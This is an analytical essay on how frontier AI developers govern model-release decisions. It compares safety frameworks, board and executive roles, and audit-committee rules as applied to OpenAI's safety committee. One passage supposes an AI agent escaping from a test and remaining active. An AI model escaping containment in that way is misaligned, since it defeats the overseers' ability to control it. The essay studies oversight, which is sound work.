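xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now part of SpaceX. xAI (2026) put its current framework into effect on 30 June, to cover the development, deployment and release of its models. SpaceX discussed the legal and regulatory risks of Grok in the papers for its own share sale, as Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported. SpaceX's directors are therefore now responsible for overseeing an AI developer as well as a rocket company. Whatever xAI's executives decide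 about Grok, the directors above them have less time for it than the board of a company that only makes AI.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board for its most advanced models. Its members are managers, not directors, so it is a management committee despite its name. Still, G42 assigns release approval to a standing body, which Anthropic, Google and Meta do not clearly do in their frameworks.

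| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Briefings on major releases for the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt them |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, report and comments afterwards; a vote if marginal risk plays a major role |
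| Google | Staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | General oversight of compliance |

### Deciding with a committee and without one

If Altman overrules OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's files contain both the group's recommendation and his contrary decision, so an investigator could later ask why he overruled it.

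At Meta, reviewers contribute to an analysis and an executive then decides. An individual reviewer may well object, but the framework does not assign any group to say yes or no before the executive does. If half the reviewers opposed a release, an investigator who found the analysis and the approval might have no way to tell. An advisory committee is therefore worth having, even when the chief executive appoints its members.

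Anthropic has another way to preserve disagreement. If one of its biologists writes that the tests for weapons knowledge were too easy, her comment goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the draft report. After they approve the report, her comment also goes to the directors and the Trust. Anthropic promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if the executives had ignored her. Anthropic's rule on forwarding comments may be more useful to a director who wants to know about internal disagreement than OpenAI's committee, whose objections the chief executive does not have to pass on.

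A committee can also obscure who is responsible. Outsiders who hear that a safety committee has reviewed a model may assume the committee approved it, even if it objected and was overruled. At Anthropic and Meta, the officials responsible for a bad decision would at least be easy to identify.

### A comparison of twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these arrangements. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had rated such frameworks before. In December 2025 they assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion and weighted the criteria to produce totals. For every score they published the passages they relied on, their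 reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so that others could check their judgement.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median governance score was 20%, while Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. OpenAI relied more on a committee of directors to oversee risk, and Anthropic on a named executive. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, while Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and was the only company to describe such a post in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score for this measure was zero.

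G42 scored 90% for its management committee on risk, but the median was again zero, so at least half of the companies got no credit for a standing group of managers that reviews these decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. A CEO-led committee is therefore not the weakest arrangement in the industry, since several companies had published less than that.

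The scores measure published commitments, not conduct. A company would score badly if it left a careful procedure unpublished, and well if it published an impressive one and ignored it. Google's councils may be stricter than its framework suggests. OpenAI's 90% could not reflect whether its board committee had ever delayed a model, and its chair confirmed only in May 2026 that it had. The researchers also note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

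Some of the texts have also changed. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier list of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which has reached version 3.4. Meta's new framework names a director responsible for risk assessment and a separate governance function that reviews the company's practices, so Meta would probably score higher today on at least one of these criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has not changed since April 2025. The study is a reasonable guide to the industry at the end of 2025, but its scores don't reliably describe Anthropic or Meta now.

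### Why the companies leave the decision to executives

The companies mostly defend flexibility and say less about why executives should be the ones to exercise it. Anthropic argues that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, because AI is developing too fast. Meta has no fixed set of tests for the same reason, and says its central review process keeps senior decision-makers involved throughout a model's development and use. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and wants safeguards proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation.

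Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. On this view, a release decision involves judging what competitors will do as well as what the model can do, and executives usually know more about competitors than outside reviewers do. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of outside review, and describes its own use of it as an experiment.

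These are good reasons for relying on judgement instead of a fixed rule, but weaker reasons for leaving that judgement to executives alone, since directors with expert staff could exercise it too. The immaturity of the science is also a poor excuse for vague governance, because a company can state who can block a release without having better tests. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because other industries offer precedents for governance, while methods of analysing AI risk are still under development.

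Anthropic's policy also counts against the idea that these decisions are too technical or strategic for directors. The hardest judgement in the policy is probably whether a dangerous model is acceptable because competitors have built similar ones, and that is the one for which Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust.

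## What goes wrong, and what is gained, when executives review their own decisions

Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies they assessed a score of 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees risk. They concluded that chief executives mostly keep wide discretion over releases, without enough challenge from directors. How much this matters depends on whether a chief executive wants what the public wants, and whether anyone else would catch a danger the chief executive missed.

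### Who pays for a delay and who pays for an accident

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a new model ready, and delaying it for more safety work would cost the company $400 million. Releasing it now carries a 2% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. The company would bear $5 billion of that in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. For simplicity, the extra work would remove the danger completely.

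| | Cost of delay | Expected harm from release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $400 million | $100 million | Release |
| Everyone, including the company | $400 million | $1 billion | Delay |

On average, releasing the model leaves the company $300 million better off but everyone taken together $600 million worse off. A chief executive who serves the company faithfully releases it, even if she is neither greedy nor careless. An outside director who has never met her, but is loyal only to the shareholders, makes the same decision for the same reason.

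With these costs, a delay benefits the company only if the chance of an accident is above 8%, but it benefits society as a whole if the chance is above 0.8%. When the chance is between those two figures, a director who thinks only of shareholders will oppose a delay that would benefit society overall.

If the chance of an accident were 10%, the company's own expected loss would be $500 million, and the outside director would vote to delay. The chief executive might still want to go ahead, perhaps because she has promised investors a launch this quarter. People would blame her for a delay now, but she might have retired before any accident. Taking the decision away from her would then help both the shareholders and the public. Removing the chief executive from the decision resolves the conflict between her interests and the company's, but not the conflict between the company's interests and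 everyone else's.

Resolving the second conflict requires either directors who answer for more than the company's profits or a company that pays for more of the harm it causes. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only its mission is an attempt to change what directors answer for. For a delay to make financial sense at a 2% risk, the company in the example would have to pay for $20 billion of the $50 billion in harm, and many companies could not pay that much.

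The example leaves out the customers, who also lose when a useful model arrives late. If the delay cost them more than $600 million, releasing the model would be better overall. A reviewer the public would blame for an accident, but never for a delay, might ignore that loss and be too cautious.

### Can people set their own interests aside?

A chief executive who understood these incentives might still fail to correct for them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

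*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm read five difficult cases and decided whether each company's accounts followed the rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that a potential investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors were only imagining a client, and they had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

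The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers then privately told the experimenters what they thought it was worth, and earned extra money if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

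Advisers on a flat fee were not measurably less biased than those who earned more when their side got a better price, so being on a side seems to have been enough to bias them. If this holds at AI companies, a chief executive without shares or a bonus would still lean towards release, and so might an outside director who thinks of herself as part of the team. But most of the participants were not professionals, and an afternoon's exercise can't show how large the bias would be among people who spend months on a decision.

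Unlike these advisers, who were judging a company that someone else had built, a chief executive reviewing a release is often judging a case that she helped to make. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The researchers then showed them the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else. For one of the five, they presented the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and told the participant that he or she had originally given a different answer.

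About half of the participants said they had noticed the trick. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own explanation, and the figure was 58% in a second experiment with 174 people. In the first experiment, people rejected 66% of their explanations for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so their judgment was more accurate as well as harsher. The people who noticed the trick had answered correctly more often at first, so the percentages may not apply to everyone.

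People examine an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion than when they already accept it. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters more than whether people wrote the argument themselves. A second reviewer who also hopes for a launch may therefore not be much stricter than the person who wrote the safety case. Asking someone to start from the view that the model should not be released would be more useful.

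A company or regulator can also change who chooses and pays the reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

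Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Repeated measurements may explain much of the improvement, and pollution is easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model.

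### How much a second opinion is worth

Two reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each misses a real danger 20% of the time, and either can stop the release, then both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are independent (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, both miss it 20% of the time and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between, and the chance that both miss the danger is

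**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

where p is the chance that each reviewer misses it and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the chance of two independent misses, and the second adds the misses that come from a common cause. At ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, so half the benefit of the second reviewer is gone. Once the first reviewer has missed the danger, the second will miss it too 60% of the time.

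Engineers who study human error make a similar adjustment. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a method with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, between one person's action and the next person's. Each level has its own equation for the chance that the second person fails.

At an AI developer, the most common cause of a high ρ is shared information. If the chief executive and the directors read the same test report, they will all miss a danger that nobody tested for. Whoever sets the agenda can also lead them all to overlook a doubtful result by giving it five minutes at the end of a long meeting. Out of deference, a director who sees a problem may not raise it, assuming that the chief executive has dealt with it. And if everyone hopes to launch, they will tend to accept the same weak argument. A chief executive's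 presence can strengthen all four causes, but directors can still rely on the same report, hope to launch and defer to her when she is absent.

Adding a reviewer can also make the existing ones less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. If two independent reviewers each became less careful and missed 45% of dangers, together they would miss about 20%, the same as a single careful reviewer who missed 20%.

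A second reviewer can also cause unnecessary delays. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and either can stop a release, two independent reviewers will hold up 19% of them. A company that values independence has to accept some of these delays.

### The case for including the chief executive

A chief executive knows things that a part-time director would take weeks to learn, such as which team always underestimates its problems, whether the engineers can finish a promised safeguard by the launch date, and what the company plans to do with the model in six months. Her questions may expose a weak safety case faster than an outsider's would.

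The formula can show how much this knowledge helps. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses 20% of dangers. If their errors were independent and her presence raised the correlation to 0.5, she would have to cut each reviewer's misses to about 7% to keep their joint misses from rising. But if they already relied on the same company reports, the correlation might be 0.5 without her. Cutting their individual misses to 15% would then reduce their joint misses from 12% to just under 9%. The argument for including her is therefore strongest where the outside reviewers are poorly informed and their errors are already correlated.

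A CEO can also act at once. When an AI agent has escaped from a test and is still active, someone has to stop it within minutes or hours, and a committee of outsiders may take that long to gather. Less urgent decisions also need the CEO's authority. If the committee asks for three more weeks of work, someone has to assign engineers and computing power to it and tell customers that the product will be late. A CEO who is in the meeting can agree to all of this there, and can warn the committee if its plan won't work. Without her, the company may promise to do the work and then not do it.

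Personal accountability may be the best reason to have executives review their own decisions. A chief executive who has heard the evidence and signed off on the decision cannot later say that nobody told her about the danger. If a separate committee handles safety, she may come to see it as someone else's job and concentrate on getting the committee's approval.

The chief executive's expertise is useful while the committee gathers evidence, and her authority is useful after it has decided. The committee can draw on both without including her in the decision, although excluding her may make her less willing to help at the other stages.

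### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models that last problem mathematically. In the model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor her, and they do both better when she tells them what she knows. She likes their advice but also likes to be in control, and well-informed directors are more likely to overrule her.

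The shareholders begin by choosing how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the directors, who may or may not have found it out for themselves. The directors investigate and decide how hard to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they choose the project. If it fails, they give her advice and she chooses. She shares her information as long as

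**V₀ − V₁ + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0**

V₀ is the CEO's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and V₁ is the smaller uncertainty that remains after informed directors advise her. She gains V₀ − V₁ from the advice. I is the board's independence, from just above 0 to 1, and I × V₁ is how much informing the directors raises the chance that they take over the decision. If they do, she gains V₁ from their better-informed choice but loses control, which is worth b to her.

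If the CEO values control highly, so that b is larger than V₁, every increase in the board's independence makes sharing information with it less attractive to her. She tells the directors everything up to a threshold level of independence and nothing above it. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board than a stricter one, because she will tell it the truth.

Adams and Ferreira argue that whether a friendly board is best depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If she cares little, she shares her information even with a fully independent board. If she cares a great deal, shareholders may prefer an independent board that has to find things out for itself. They also argue that more independence won't improve governance unless directors get better access to information.

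Adams and Ferreira then consider two separate bodies, one that only advises and one that only monitors. The chief executive can speak freely to the advisers as long as they don't pass on what she says. The monitors should be fully independent, because being friendly to her no longer has any benefit. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the same is true of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts. The same reasoning should apply to a safety committee that only checks releases, but one that also helps to plan products would still face the original dilemma.

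In the model, a chief executive who values control enough tells the monitors nothing, even when they sit in a separate body, so they can act only on what they learn elsewhere. Shareholders still prefer two bodies to one when her attachment to control is strong enough. A founder who would hate to lose control of a decision is therefore a reason to have a separate monitor, provided that the monitor has its own sources of information.

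### When insiders should have control

Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, asked whether insiders or outsiders should control a board when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their model, insiders are biased towards a larger company. Outsiders want the most profitable decision but have to work to understand the business. Whichever side controls the board can make the decision or hand it to the other side, and neither side tells the other everything it knows.

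An invented example shows the central trade-off between management's knowledge and its bias. A company must decide how many weeks to delay a model, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of the error. Management's private knowledge typically changes the right answer by four weeks in one direction or the other, but management also likes to launch three weeks too early. If the outside directors decide without that knowledge, the average harm is 4², or 16. If management decides, the harm is 3², or 9, so the directors should leave the decision to management. If management wanted to launch six weeks too early, the harm would be 36, and the directors should decide for themselves even without management's knowledge.

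Insider control is best for shareholders when insiders' knowledge matters much more than outsiders' and insiders' bias is small. When both kinds of knowledge matter about equally, Harris and Raviv find that outsiders should have control, as long as learning about the company is not too hard for them. The case for giving a safety committee control is therefore stronger if its members are experts rather than generalists. Adding more outsiders is a poor substitute for expertise, because each may leave the hard work to the others.

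Harris and Raviv also apply the model to audit committees, assuming that outsiders know nothing that insiders don't. Unless the insiders' bias is large, outsiders then let them write the earnings report, and it makes no difference who controls the committee. Harris and Raviv think this could explain why several studies found no link between independent audit committees and accurate accounts. Similarly, a safety committee that hears only from management could have every legal power it needs and still find that its best choice is always to trust the people it oversees.

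### When the harm falls on people outside the company

Both models measure success by what shareholders gain, and their outside directors want the same thing as the shareholders. Nobody in either model represents the public. In the example of the 2% risk, a friendly board that heard everything from the chief executive would learn that the release was worth $300 million to the company, and would approve it. The problem is that better information would make the directors better at serving shareholders.

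Adams and Ferreira recommend letting shareholders choose between one board and two, because shareholders bear the consequences. That advice changes for an AI developer, where many of the people who would bear the consequences own no shares.

The reasoning about information is easier to extend to public oversight. A chief executive has reason to be guarded with anyone who might stop her, whether they represent shareholders or the public. But the case for a friendly board is weaker when the overseers represent the public, because their aims usually differ from hers more than shareholders' aims do.

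In Adams and Ferreira's model, directors who want something different from the chief executive will slant their advice, and she knows it. Once their preferences differ from hers by at least a quarter of the whole range of uncertainty, their advice is useless to her, so she has no reason to share information to get it. Making the board friendlier then has no benefit, and full independence is best. In Harris and Raviv's model, a larger bias also usually favours outside control, but in some cases it damages communication so much that insider control becomes better.

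However, the company and the public want the same decision if an accident is very likely or extremely unlikely. Some chief executives may also fear a catastrophe more than their investors do. If a chief executive wanted to delay and the outside directors cared only about profit, giving those directors control would make the public less safe. Independence from management helps the public only if the independent directors have some reason to care about the public.

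Another difference is that both models treat errors in either direction as equally bad, so launching two weeks too early counts the same as launching two weeks too late. A company can recover from a late launch, but some accidents cannot be undone. This strengthens the case for letting outsiders stop a release, even when they know less than management and will sometimes be wrong.

### Attending, voting and chairing

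A chief executive can attend a safety committee's meetings as a guest, vote as a member, or chair it. These roles differ more than they appear to. For example, a committee might have five outside directors and decide by majority. Each director independently misses 20% of dangers, and the committee blocks a release when at least three see the danger. The figures are again invented, and the last two rows assume the chief executive takes one of the five seats and always votes for release.

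| Arrangement | Dangers the committee misses |
|---|---|
| Five outside directors alone | 6% |
| The chief executive attends, and her knowledge cuts each director's misses to 10% | 1% |
| The chief executive attends, and deference raises each director's misses to 30% | 16% |
| The chief executive votes | 18% |
| The chief executive votes, chairs and keeps one danger in ten off the agenda | 26% |

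The chief executive's attendance could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, so how the committee runs its meetings matters. The committee could let her present the evidence and answer questions, then ask her to leave before members discuss it. Members could also write down their views before she speaks. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting staff with technical knowledge, and mention that Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI, regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Engineers can supply much of the same knowledge as the chief executive and have less authority over the directors, but they may hesitate to contradict her if she is present.

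The CEO's absence would not remove all the bias. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, some advisers never met the people they represented, yet their private estimates still leaned $1.4 million towards their own side. The other advisers' estimates leaned $3.5 million, but the experiment had so few participants that the difference could be due to chance.

Giving the chief executive a vote adds little to what she could contribute by attending as a guest. Suppose that, with the help of her knowledge, the other four members each missed only 10% of dangers. If she always voted for release, the committee would miss about 5% of dangers, compared with 1% if she had only attended. Schuett and colleagues say that ethics board members must abstain when they have a conflict of interest. Under that rule, a chief executive on a committee that reviews releases would have to abstain from nearly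 every important vote.

Giving the chief executive a vote could improve deliberation, which is a better argument for it than her expertise. Adams and Ferreira cite Joseph Bower, who wrote that formally outvoting a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" that person. Directors may therefore try to persuade her rather than outvote her, and she may take their arguments more seriously if she has to vote alongside them. But the same reluctance to outvote her could lead directors to approve a release that they would have stopped in her absence. They can also try to persuade her just as well before a vote in which she takes no part.

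Chair is the hardest committee role to justify giving a chief executive, because the other members cannot vote on a danger that she has kept off the agenda. The advantages of including her do not depend on her being the chair. She can explain the evidence as a guest and carry out the committee's decision. She can also be personally accountable without a seat, as American chief executives are when they certify their companies' financial statements under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A developer could require its chief executive to sign a similar statement that the committee has received all the important evidence about a model, including her own staff's objections.

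## Audit committees and the rules on who counts as independent

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts but keeps them off the audit committee, which oversees those accounts and the outside auditor. At most companies listed on an American stock exchange, only independent directors may serve on this committee. The audit committee is the nearest legal model for an independent safety committee. Congress passed the Act after audit oversight failed at two large companies.

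### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding losses and debts in partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer ran. Its audit committee had no executives, and its chair, a former dean of Stanford's business school, had taught accounting. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, warned the committee early in 1999 that some of Enron's accounting pushed the limits and that others might not accept it. Later that year the board allowed the chief financial officer to set up partnerships that did business with Enron.

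Some of these outside directors had ties to Enron's management. Enron paid John Wakeham, a member of the committee, $6,000 a month as a consultant on top of his director's pay. Enron and its chairman had given nearly $600,000 to the cancer hospital that another member ran. Andersen had a bigger conflict. In 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it risked losing both if it upset the executives.

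WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in July 2002. Its executives had recorded everyday running costs as investments, and the false entries eventually came to about $11 billion. Investigators later found that its audit committee had met for as little as three to five hours a year. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, uncovered the fraud. The chief financial officer, who was behind it and was one of her bosses, asked her to postpone her review, but she went to the chair of the audit committee.

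Enron's audit committee had no executives on it, so a ban on executives would not have changed its membership. Its auditor did not answer to the committee, and some members had financial ties to the company. WorldCom's committee spent too little time on its work to find the fraud by itself. The law that followed therefore covers much more than who can be a member.

### Who may sit on an audit committee

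Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make the stock exchanges refuse to list companies without an audit committee that met the Act's standards. The SEC did so in April 2003 in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which created Rule 10A-3. A company that breaks the rule and does not fix the violation can lose its listing.

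The current *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR requires every committee member to be a director, which keeps ordinary staff off the committee. Members may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small. The ban also covers fees to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the member is a partner or executive. Members also may not be "affiliates", meaning people who control the company or are under its control. The rule does not count people as controlling the company if they own 10% or less of its voting shares and are not executive officers. Owning more does not automatically disqualify a member.

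The exchanges add their own tests. Under the rules of the NYSE, the New York Stock Exchange, a director is independent only if the board decides that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

- The director has worked for the company in the past three years.
- The director has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of those three years, apart from directors' fees and pensions.
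- The director works for another company whose payments to or from this one exceed $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater.

Wakeham's $72,000 a year would fall below the exchange's limit on pay, but Rule 10A-3 would bar him from an audit committee because it allows no consulting fees. The donations to the hospital would be harder to catch because the exchange does not count gifts to charities towards the limit on payments, and companies must disclose them only above a similar threshold. A professor whose university receives research gifts from an AI developer could therefore pass the numerical tests, although the board would still have to consider whether the gifts mattered.

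These rules mostly test whether directors are independent of executives. The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, so it does not treat "ownership of even a significant amount of stock" as disqualifying in itself. A venture investor whose fund loses money whenever a model is late could therefore still serve on an AI developer's audit committee. This makes sense for overseeing accounts, because false accounts harm shareholders, and an investor therefore has good reason to want true ones. But the investor has less reason to want a costly delay that mainly protects the public.

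Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, has its own audit committee rule, which the Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* describes as complying with Rule 10A-3. It adds a requirement that no member has helped prepare the company's accounts in the past three years, so that members are independent of the work they review. An equivalent rule for a safety committee would exclude anyone who had recently helped write a safety case, and perhaps anyone who had approved the launch plan that the safety case supports.

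Members also need to understand what they review. The NYSE requires an audit committee to have at least three members, all of whom must be able to read financial statements or learn to within a reasonable time. At least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The board judges whether members meet these requirements, so a lenient board could accept weak qualifications.

### What the committee controls

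Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee itself appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It also settles disagreements between the auditor and management about the accounts. If an auditor thinks a company has recorded a sale too early and the chief financial officer disagrees, the dispute goes to committee members who work for neither of them. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a committee that chose the outside testers and heard their objections before the executives resolved them.

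The committee must have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs, and under the eCFR text the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. Otherwise executives could block the committee's inquiries by refusing to pay for them.

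The exchanges also require non-executive directors to meet regularly without management. On the New York exchange, the audit committee must also meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. An internal auditor with doubts about the finance department can then raise them without asking for a private meeting, which might attract attention.

A newly listed company needs only one independent member on its audit committee when it lists, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. An AI developer that has just gone public may therefore still have an insider on its audit committee.

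### What a founder-controlled company may skip

The exchanges relax some of these rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. On the New York exchange, such a company does not need a board with an independent majority, or independent committees for nominating directors and setting executives' pay. But it must still have an independent audit committee and an internal audit function. It must also hold the regular meetings without management, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in its handbook for listed companies.

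SpaceX, which owns xAI, chose to use these exemptions. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, a letter to SpaceX's board. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the share sale and was chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Only holders of a special class of shares, most of which he owned, could remove him. SpaceX still had to have a fully independent audit committee, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*. Meta is also a controlled company, but most of its directors are independent.

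The case of Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, illustrates a gap left by the exemptions. In a summary of the directors' interests, the radio station KFGO reported that subsidiaries of his investment firm had entered into leases for AI infrastructure worth about $20.2 billion, which SpaceX or its affiliates guaranteed. A connection that large would probably keep a director off the audit committee. No exchange rule stops the same director from overseeing the safety of xAI's models, because the exchanges do not require a safety committee. A law article, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups as a way to fill this gap.

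OpenAI could soon face the same rules, as Not For Private Gain notes reports that it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Since the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company and could skip the same requirements as SpaceX. However, OpenAI gave up most of that freedom in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires OpenAI Group to have a majority of independent directors. Its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations must consist entirely of independent directors.

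The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is not on that list. The memorandum restricts who may chair the committee but does not require its other members to be independent. OpenAI also might not have to report a change of members to the attorney general as a change to the committee's authority. Unless the unpublished board resolution of September 2024 forbids it, the Foundation could apparently put Sam Altman back on the SSC, although OpenAI Group could not put him on its audit committee. The heavy criticism OpenAI would face is a weaker safeguard than a written rule.

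### OpenAI's safety committee against the audit rules

The standards for audit committees are a useful comparison for the SSC because lawmakers wrote them for a committee with a similar job, although no law has ever required the SSC to meet them. The table applies these standards to the original committee of May 2024 and to the present one, assuming Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman still serve with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Inside Philanthropy listed D'Angelo and Nakasone as members in 2026.

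| Audit committee rule | May 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Only directors may be members | Fails: five of nine were staff | Passes |
| No executives | Fails: Altman was a member | Passes |
| No consulting fees | Staff drew salaries; no known fees to the outside directors | No known fees |
| No affiliates | Fails: Altman was an executive officer | Probably passes; the rule tolerates seats on two related boards |
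| No large business ties | Uncertain for Taylor and D'Angelo | Uncertain for D'Angelo |
| An expert among the independent members | Doubtful: the safety specialists were staff | Passes: Kolter and Christiano |
| Appoints and oversees the outside examiner | No sign of this | Unclear |
| Confidential channel for complaints | None announced | The company must have one; the committee's own role is unclear |
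| Own advisers and budget | None announced | No known staff; the Foundation's board settles disputes over resources |
| Meets without management | Impossible with every member present | Possible, but its practice is not public |

Removing Altman and the staff fixed only part of the membership problem, because the outside directors had business ties. Bret Taylor had co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service software on AI models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, has offered access to models from OpenAI and its rivals through its Poe service. If Quora pays OpenAI more than $1 million a year and more than 2% of its own revenue, D'Angelo would not be independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules. Nasdaq compares payments with the recipient's revenue, so the same payment to a company as large as OpenAI would not disqualify him under its rules.

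OpenAI's *Our structure* described every director of the Foundation except Altman as independent, without saying which test the company had used. Under the memorandum, independent directors of OpenAI Group must not be employees or managers and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a relationship could do so, and the memorandum sets no financial limits like those the exchanges use. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its standard and name the directors who meet it.

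The current members who sit on both boards would pass the test for affiliates. Rule 10A-3 allows an audit committee member to be a director of a related company if the member is otherwise independent and receives only ordinary directors' pay from each company. The attorneys general were stricter about Kolter, who cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. Nasdaq's ban on people who prepared the accounts is a better basis than the affiliate test for objecting to overlapping boards, because it concerns independence from the decision under review.

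The committee has improved most on expertise. In May 2024 its specialists in AI safety were all people who worked for Altman. Kolter's research includes automated methods for testing how robust AI models are, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, well outside the exchange's three-year limit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. A director with those views has a strong reason to ask difficult questions, which a test based on fees or employment would not have revealed.

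The committee has made less visible progress on resources. In 2024, OpenAI said that it would retain outside experts to support the committee, including the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce, whereas an audit committee would have hired its own. OpenAI has since published protocols for its new outside assessors, which cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. If the SSC does not choose these assessors or settle those disputes, it is in a weaker position than an audit committee, even though it can halt a release.

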